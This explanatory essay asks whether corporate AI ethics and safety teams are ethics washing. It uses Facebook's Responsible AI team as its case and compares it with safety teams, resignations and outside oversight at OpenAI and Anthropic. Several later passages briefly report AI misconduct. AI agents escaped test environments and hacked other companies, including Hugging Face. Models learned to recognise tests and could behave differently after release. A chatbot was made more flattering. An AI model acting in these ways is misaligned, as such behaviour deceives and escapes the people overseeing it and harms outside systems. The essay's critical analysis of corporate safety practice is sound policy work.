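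In the June 2021 post, three months after her story, Facebook made the broader claim that the team's overall goal was to ensure that AI at Facebook "benefits people and society." The five pillars were privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. None of them covers what the feed should optimize. The post does mention separate integrity teams and a Responsible Innovation team. Facebook explained elsewhere that the Responsible Innovation team's framework included "constructive discourse" and well-being. A careful reader could have inferred that other teams handled misinformation, but not that those teams' proposals often failed when they threatened engagement.

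This omission is misleading, and it is the best argument for calling the team's publicity ethics washing, though it is weaker evidence than a direct contradiction. Monika Bickert, the policy executive, denied that Facebook put engagement before safety, which conflicts with Stepanov's account of Zuckerberg's condition for changing the ranking. Her denial is much closer to ethics washing on the behavioral account, but it has nothing to do with the Responsible AI team.

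Suppose Facebook had given the team a veto over every biased model but no say over what ranking optimized. The team would easily pass the test of power. The company could cite the team's real successes as evidence that its AI was responsible in general, and people would have better reason to believe this than if the team had been a sham. The test cannot detect this kind of ethics washing, because the problem is how the company chose the team's mandate and what it tells people about the harms it leaves out.

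One of Facebook's projects came close to ethics washing. Hao reported that leaders pushed hard for a model to detect users who might be about to livestream a suicide. The model required no changes to ranking, barely affected engagement and helped to fend off bad press. A former researcher called it "more of a PR stunt," because he doubted that software could make such a prediction from a few seconds of video. Facebook disputed this and said that the team had since identified users at risk and increased the number of wellness checks, but it did not publish the model's accuracy. If the model works, it was worth building, even though Facebook gave up little engagement for it. It would be ethics washing only if Facebook used it to suggest that it was also dealing with problems whose solutions would reduce engagement more.

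### Sincere staff and safety washing

Hao was convinced that Quiñonero Candela took his job seriously. He read about algorithmic fairness and the history of technology, consulted civil rights experts and moral philosophers, and stayed at Facebook because he believed he could do more good by changing it than by leaving. His sincerity is weak evidence of the company's, since a company can publicize the work of sincere people and ignore their advice. A team's lack of power also doesn't prove that anyone was deceiving the public. Outsiders can criticize a company for openly giving a team a narrow mandate, but that isn't ethics washing.

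Safety washing, in its broad sense, is the related accusation that a company misleads people into thinking that its products are safe or that safety is a high priority. In *Beware safety-washing*, Vaintrob (2023) lists tactics such as focusing on a convenient approach to safety and treating other desirable qualities of an AI system as if they were safety. A company could also publicize a safety team without giving it much power, which would be the closest parallel to what critics say about Facebook.

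The narrower sense comes from *Safetywashing* (2024), which is about presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can train a larger model, report a better safety score, and take credit for safety work it never did. *Safetywashing* recommends that benchmarks not correlate with capability, and that developers claim better safety only when they have improved it more than general progress would have. A company can safety wash in this way without having a safety team.

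Accusations of safety washing are harder to settle than accusations of greenwashing. An outsider can often compare a company's environmental claims with its emissions, but experts disagree about which approaches to AI safety are right. People can easily use the label to attack others who have different priorities. A researcher who believes that biased models do more harm than polarizing ones, and works on bias under the name of responsible AI, is not misleading anyone.

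The vocabulary of AI companies has also moved toward safety. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" and its variants seven times. These counts are evidence of which commitments the company advertises, but they don't measure whether it keeps them.

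### Ethics teams at other companies

Interviews suggest that Facebook's team was fairly typical in its lack of authority. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI. Most found product teams friendly but could not require changes before a launch, and managers had little incentive to delay one. One interviewee, a former intern at a company that depended on engagement, had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful product alone than by limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong. Hao described a similar burden of proof at Facebook. The intern also had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to learn what earlier staff had tried.

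Some interviewees got products changed, usually by finding allies or by presenting an ethical problem as a product defect. Partly for this reason, Ali and colleagues considered the usual idea of ethics washing "overly simplistic" and preferred the term decoupling. Decoupling occurs when a company fails to put its policy into practice, or when it does so faithfully but doesn't get the result it advertised. Facebook's optional fairness checks are closer to the first kind. Its fairness work would be an example of the second if Facebook had offered it as a remedy for polarization.

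The researchers recommended giving ethics staff formal authority and involving them early. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) describes companies where product teams must complete an impact assessment at the start of a project, and the ethics team joins if the assessment shows a serious risk of unfairness. Ali warned that this process could become a box-checking exercise.

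*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found a similar lack of authority among 26 people interviewed about their work on AI ethics in the United States. They made the most progress when they could argue that a change would help with regulation or improve the product. This led to a narrow kind of ethics that had trouble dealing with other concerns.

This finding suggests an explanation for Facebook's choice that does not depend on Zuckerberg's motives. Bias could break the law, and engineers could treat it as an error in a model. A feed that polarizes people while increasing engagement is working as designed, and no comparable law prohibited it. A team with broad freedom but few resources might well have come to focus on bias even without the September 2018 meeting.

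Both studies rely mainly on what ethics staff said about their own work, and neither measured how products changed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements, so the sample may not be representative. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, reports meaningful progress but also limited training and uneven support from employers. Ethics teams often seem to have little authority, but these studies do not show that most are symbolic.

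### Whether such work has value anyway

Bietti warns against "ethics bashing," which means dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse the word. Moral reasoning can help people see what they disagree about and judge whether a policy, such as letting companies regulate themselves, is acceptable. It can be worthwhile for the people who do it as well as for its results. In principle, someone inside a company can do valuable ethical work even if the company exploits it for publicity.

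She is much less hopeful about what happens in practice, where she expects little benefit to society because the company sets the limits of the work and makes the final decision. Her example is IBM's decision in June 2020 to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, which she attributes to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd rather than to IBM's internal ethics process. She also thinks ethical work loses much of its intrinsic value if staff may only ask the questions their employer allows. For example, they might make facial recognition equally accurate for Black and white people but never ask whether the police should use it.

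By this standard, the Responsible AI team did somewhat better than one would expect from its mandate, because in its paper on fairness it asked, if only in general terms, whether a product's goals might need rethinking.

Bietti's last objection is that even ethics programs that do some good can draw attention to the problems a company is willing to discuss and away from the rest. Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that rules on disputed decisions about content. The board may make those decisions fairer, but it leaves Facebook free to run its feed algorithms as it likes. Hao made a similar complaint about the Responsible AI team. Bietti allows for exceptions, but she wants most ethical scrutiny to happen outside companies, with independent funding.

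The housing ads system only partly supports her view. Meta changed how it delivered the ads only when a settlement with the Justice Department required it to, much as she would predict. But Meta counted the system among its Responsible AI efforts, and it would probably have been harder to build if no one at the company had spent the previous years learning to measure bias.

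## What the case implies for safety teams at AI companies

Facebook's Responsible AI team did useful work on bias, while a problem that would have cost the company engagement stayed outside its mandate. Someone who expects AI companies to repeat this could argue from four premises:

1. A safety team gets its mandate, its money and its say over releases from the company's leadership.
2. Leadership starves or redirects safety work that conflicts with the company's core incentive, meaning whatever the company most rewards.
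3. The core incentives of AI companies, such as engagement, advertising revenue and being first with a stronger model, conflict with safety.
4. Nothing outside the company corrects this.

If all four are true, the existence of a safety team is weak evidence that the company is dealing with the risks it would lose the most by reducing.

Having a safety team is only weak evidence that a company is dealing with its costliest risks. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is doing so. A company that is would almost certainly have a safety team, but if 90% of companies that neglect those risks also have one, learning about the team should raise the estimate only to about 32%. Canceling a finished model is expensive, so a neglectful company is less likely to do it. Suppose careful companies would cancel 80% of the models that fail their safety tests, and neglectful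 ones 20%. A cancellation should then raise the estimate from 30% to 63%. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a costly decision is better evidence than a team or a set of published principles.

### Who makes the comparison

Few people have made this argument from the Responsible AI team itself. In the week of Hao's story, VentureBeat discussed it alongside Google's firing of two leaders of its ethics team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Hao told Factually that Facebook's staff "work on things that really support Facebook's growth" and not on things that undermine it, which is close to a general rule, but she was talking about one company. Her 2025 book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, makes a different argument, that AI companies extract data, labor and resources much as empires did, and a long online synopsis of its opening chapters doesn't mention Facebook's team.

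Comparisons with Facebook as a whole are more common. The Atlantic published *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now* in June 2024, after 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from other firms signed a letter saying that the public should not trust the leading AI companies.

Zoë Hitzig drew a more specific parallel with Facebook in February 2026, when she resigned from OpenAI over the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she recalled that Facebook had once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, but had not kept those promises for long. She feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships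 and religious beliefs, which they had shared because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She did not object to advertising as such, and she expected the first ads to follow the company's principles. But she worried about later ones, because OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules."

OpenAI had promised to keep ads clearly separate from the chatbot's answers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the ads as a way to serve people who can't afford a subscription. Hitzig's essay is a prediction about whether the company will keep that promise. It supports the premise about incentives, but it isn't evidence about what leadership does to safety teams.

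Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive who had previously worked at Meta, made the same comparison in OpenAI's favor. She said that Meta had not done well at anticipating harm to society, whereas OpenAI had "both the culture and the prioritization" to address risks up front. But she also said that new behaviors emerged every week with the features OpenAI launched, and that each was "another safety challenge to address" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI would find it hard to address these risks up front if they became apparent only after launch.

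### From Facebook to OpenAI's Preparedness team

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led Responsible AI at Facebook, joined OpenAI in 2024 after two years at LinkedIn. That July he took over Preparedness, a team that tests whether models could help someone create a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, or could begin to pursue goals of their own. The job gave him much of what he had lacked at Facebook, where product teams could ignore Fairness Flow. Preparedness tested OpenAI's main product, and a colleague there described its work as "on the critical path to releasing our products."

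He left the role within a year. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported. That July, in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), he said he had been a manager since 2009 and felt that he was talking about technology he no longer knew how to build. When Altman offered him a bigger leadership role, he asked for an internship instead. He spent three months testing how well models answered health questions, then agreed to become head of recruiting.

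He gave this account at a company event about working at OpenAI, so he had good reason to be positive. Still, Obsolete did not report any dispute behind the move, and the offer of a promotion makes it unlikely that Altman wanted to sideline him. His career shows that the two companies drew on the same small group of experts, but not that OpenAI treated his second team as Facebook had treated his first.

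OpenAI's later handling of the post is more informative. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put safety governance under an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, and had divided the preparedness work among several teams. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* reported that the post still had no dedicated permanent head. OpenAI was offering a base salary of $550,000, plus equity, to someone who would set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. In 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at its competitor Anthropic (The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). The long vacancy suggests that leadership was willing to go without a single person in charge of catastrophic risks, but recruiting a specialist from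 a rival makes it unlikely that the company wanted to wind the work down.

Chloé Bakalar, lead author on the Responsible AI team's 2021 fairness paper, also went to OpenAI, where she was ethics lead from August 2025 to July 2026. A person familiar with her role told the Financial Times that she had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that the company had not replaced her (Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*). A spokesperson replied that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI." Facebook had said much the same about misinformation in 2021, and it was partly right. Bakalar had told a conference that no AI developer should rely on one person as its moral center. A company can follow that advice by making many people responsible for ethics, but if ethics is nobody's main job, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the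 company has done so.

### What leadership controls

OpenAI's record supports the premise that leadership decides what a safety team gets. In 2023 the company announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, and pledged 20% of its computing power to the effort. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Fortune later reported that the team never received the computing power it was promised. This is a better example of a company denying resources to a safety team than anything Hao reported about Responsible AI, because OpenAI had named a figure in advance.

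Superalignment's successor, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist," according to The Next Web. The company later merged its safety organization into research, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. OpenAI justified the merger partly as a way to give safety staff a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions." Meta had made a similar case for moving its Responsible AI staff into product groups. The reason is respectable, but outsiders can't tell whether such a move worked until they see decisions that came out differently because of it.

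The number of departures is weaker evidence than it seems, and the reasons people give for leaving are more useful. People often change jobs in this industry, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported the safety exits alongside a change in the leadership of OpenAI's revenue organization.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the fall of 2026. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI tracks and limits catastrophic risks (Central News Agency's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026)). He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI worked by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures," and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)).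 He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants and airlines, which use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake doesn't become a disaster. He also warned that models were getting better at recognizing tests, so a model might behave well in testing and differently after release.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address some of Robinson's points, but his main objection was to the pace of launches. Unlike Facebook's team, he had a mandate to report on the risks of the main product, and the company published the reports. By his account, there was not enough time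 and care between launches.

Leadership's control has limits. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which Altman left in 2024, and the company publishes the framework it uses to judge its models. Outsiders can compare a published threshold with what the company does, whereas Facebook's reviews of ranking changes were secret until employees leaked them. But the committee makes recommendations to the full board, and the company can rewrite the framework. When OpenAI rewrote it in April 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler welcomed the update but noted that it dropped a promise to run tests on versions of its models trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering.

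Employees also have power that Facebook's team never used. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, and hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to resign. Microsoft offered Altman a job, which gave the staff somewhere to go, and he was soon back in charge. The employees showed that they could overrule the people formally responsible for the company's mission, though in this case they did so to restore the chief executive.

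The best objection to the premise about starved and redirected work is that AI companies do sometimes delay their products for safety reasons. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow development of its Astra model to strengthen security. In late September, it shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Both decisions came after OpenAI's models had hacked another company during testing and the US government had begun to restrict the release of powerful models, so it is hard to say what leadership would have done without outside pressure. Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that scrapping the launch looked right but that OpenAI shouldn't have been the one to decide.

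A company can also accept a smaller sacrifice. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data, and the model then beats its predecessor on a hacking test by 50 points instead of 60. The developer has given up a sixth of the improvement. Facebook's leaders did something similar when they approved weaker versions of ranking changes. Such compromises count against the claim that leadership always blocks work that requires a sacrifice, but they do little to reassure someone who thinks the remaining risk is too high.

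### Where safety and the business conflict

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny that safety and capability are inherently in conflict. They argue that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they don't (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Much of this is true. Customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions or deletes their files, so a company can make money by fixing those problems. Much of a safety team's work may therefore improve the product.

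But this is also how a company could repeat Facebook's 2018 choice to prioritize work on bias over work on ranking. A safety team could be well funded and succeed at making models obedient and pleasant to use, while nobody had the authority to delay a launch or slow down training. The premise about conflicting incentives requires only that some serious risks be expensive to reduce, not that every kind of safety work be unprofitable.

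Optimizing for engagement may create risks of this kind. Hitzig wrote that OpenAI was already doing so and had made its chatbot more flattering despite internal warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. If users come back because they enjoy the flattery, a team that wants to remove it faces the same problem as Facebook's integrity staff.

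The race to build stronger models has no close parallel in the Facebook case. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. In his view, they keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Facebook's leaders, by contrast, disputed that their product did much harm, and they risked trouble with Congress rather than their own lives, so one might expect AI developers to be more careful.

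This is a serious objection, but the race is most of the answer to it. A company that slows down alone loses customers and influence, and reduces the danger only slightly if its rivals carry on. Leaders who sincerely fear a catastrophe can therefore make the same decision as leaders who don't. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, complained that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have both backed an industry-wide slowdown. But companies that agreed to one among themselves could face antitrust liability, as former Anthropic safety researcher Joe Benton pointed out in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Even a safety team that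 its employer respects can't solve that problem.

### Pressure from outside

The claim that nothing outside the company corrects its incentives is the weakest of the four premises. It wasn't quite true of Facebook, which changed how it delivered housing ads because of a settlement with the Justice Department. It is less true of AI companies now. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026).

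These powers are new, and their limits are uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the law would apply to a model once it was on sale but might not apply to an accident during its development.

Independent evaluators are another check. In August 2026 METR, which assesses risks from AI systems, published an investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Benton wants outside checks to become routine because he thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He called on companies to disclose more about how fast their models are improving, to report near-misses as well as accidents, and to let independent assessors verify that the companies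 meet minimum safety standards.

An independent assessment would be much better evidence about a company than the existence of its safety team. But if the assessment depends on the company's consent, the company can refuse it or limit what the assessors see.

### Whether safety staff should leave

In an essay for Transformer on October 8, 2026, Bengio called on people who prioritize safety to leave the frontier AI companies. He conceded that they had real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thought their work wasn't slowing the race enough, in part because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected each company's claim that it must win because only it would behave responsibly. Bengio has a stake in this, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing AI meant to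 be safe by design, and he wants some of these people to join such efforts. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so he could at least offer an alternative to people who left.

Many of those who stay agree with those who leave about the danger. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives," Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was right about the risk. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Neither Hubinger nor Marks resigned.

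Benton, who used to report to Hubinger, said his colleagues believed that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place, and that if they continued, they might take part in enormous harm. Coxon less kindly described the mood as "almost resignation," where people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Quiñonero Candela had also stayed at Facebook because he thought he could do more good from inside.

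The Facebook case suggests that the value of staying at a company depends on the work. Staff who learned to measure bias could help when the law required fairer ads, while staff who stayed to change how Facebook ranked content were usually overruled. At an AI company, someone whose test results can stop a launch has a good reason to stay. The reason is weaker for someone whose proposals would slow the training of the company's next model, unless leadership has shown that it will sometimes agree to such proposals.

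If every worried employee left at once, the public might also learn less about AI companies, and evaluators would have fewer allies inside them. Haugen and Robinson could describe their companies' failings in detail because they had spent years inside. Benton left to join METR, hoping to make the frontier more visible to outsiders, but METR also needs people inside who will give it data and answer its questions honestly. Bengio's call is most persuasive for employees who have already proposed something costly, seen leadership reject it, and can say so in public.
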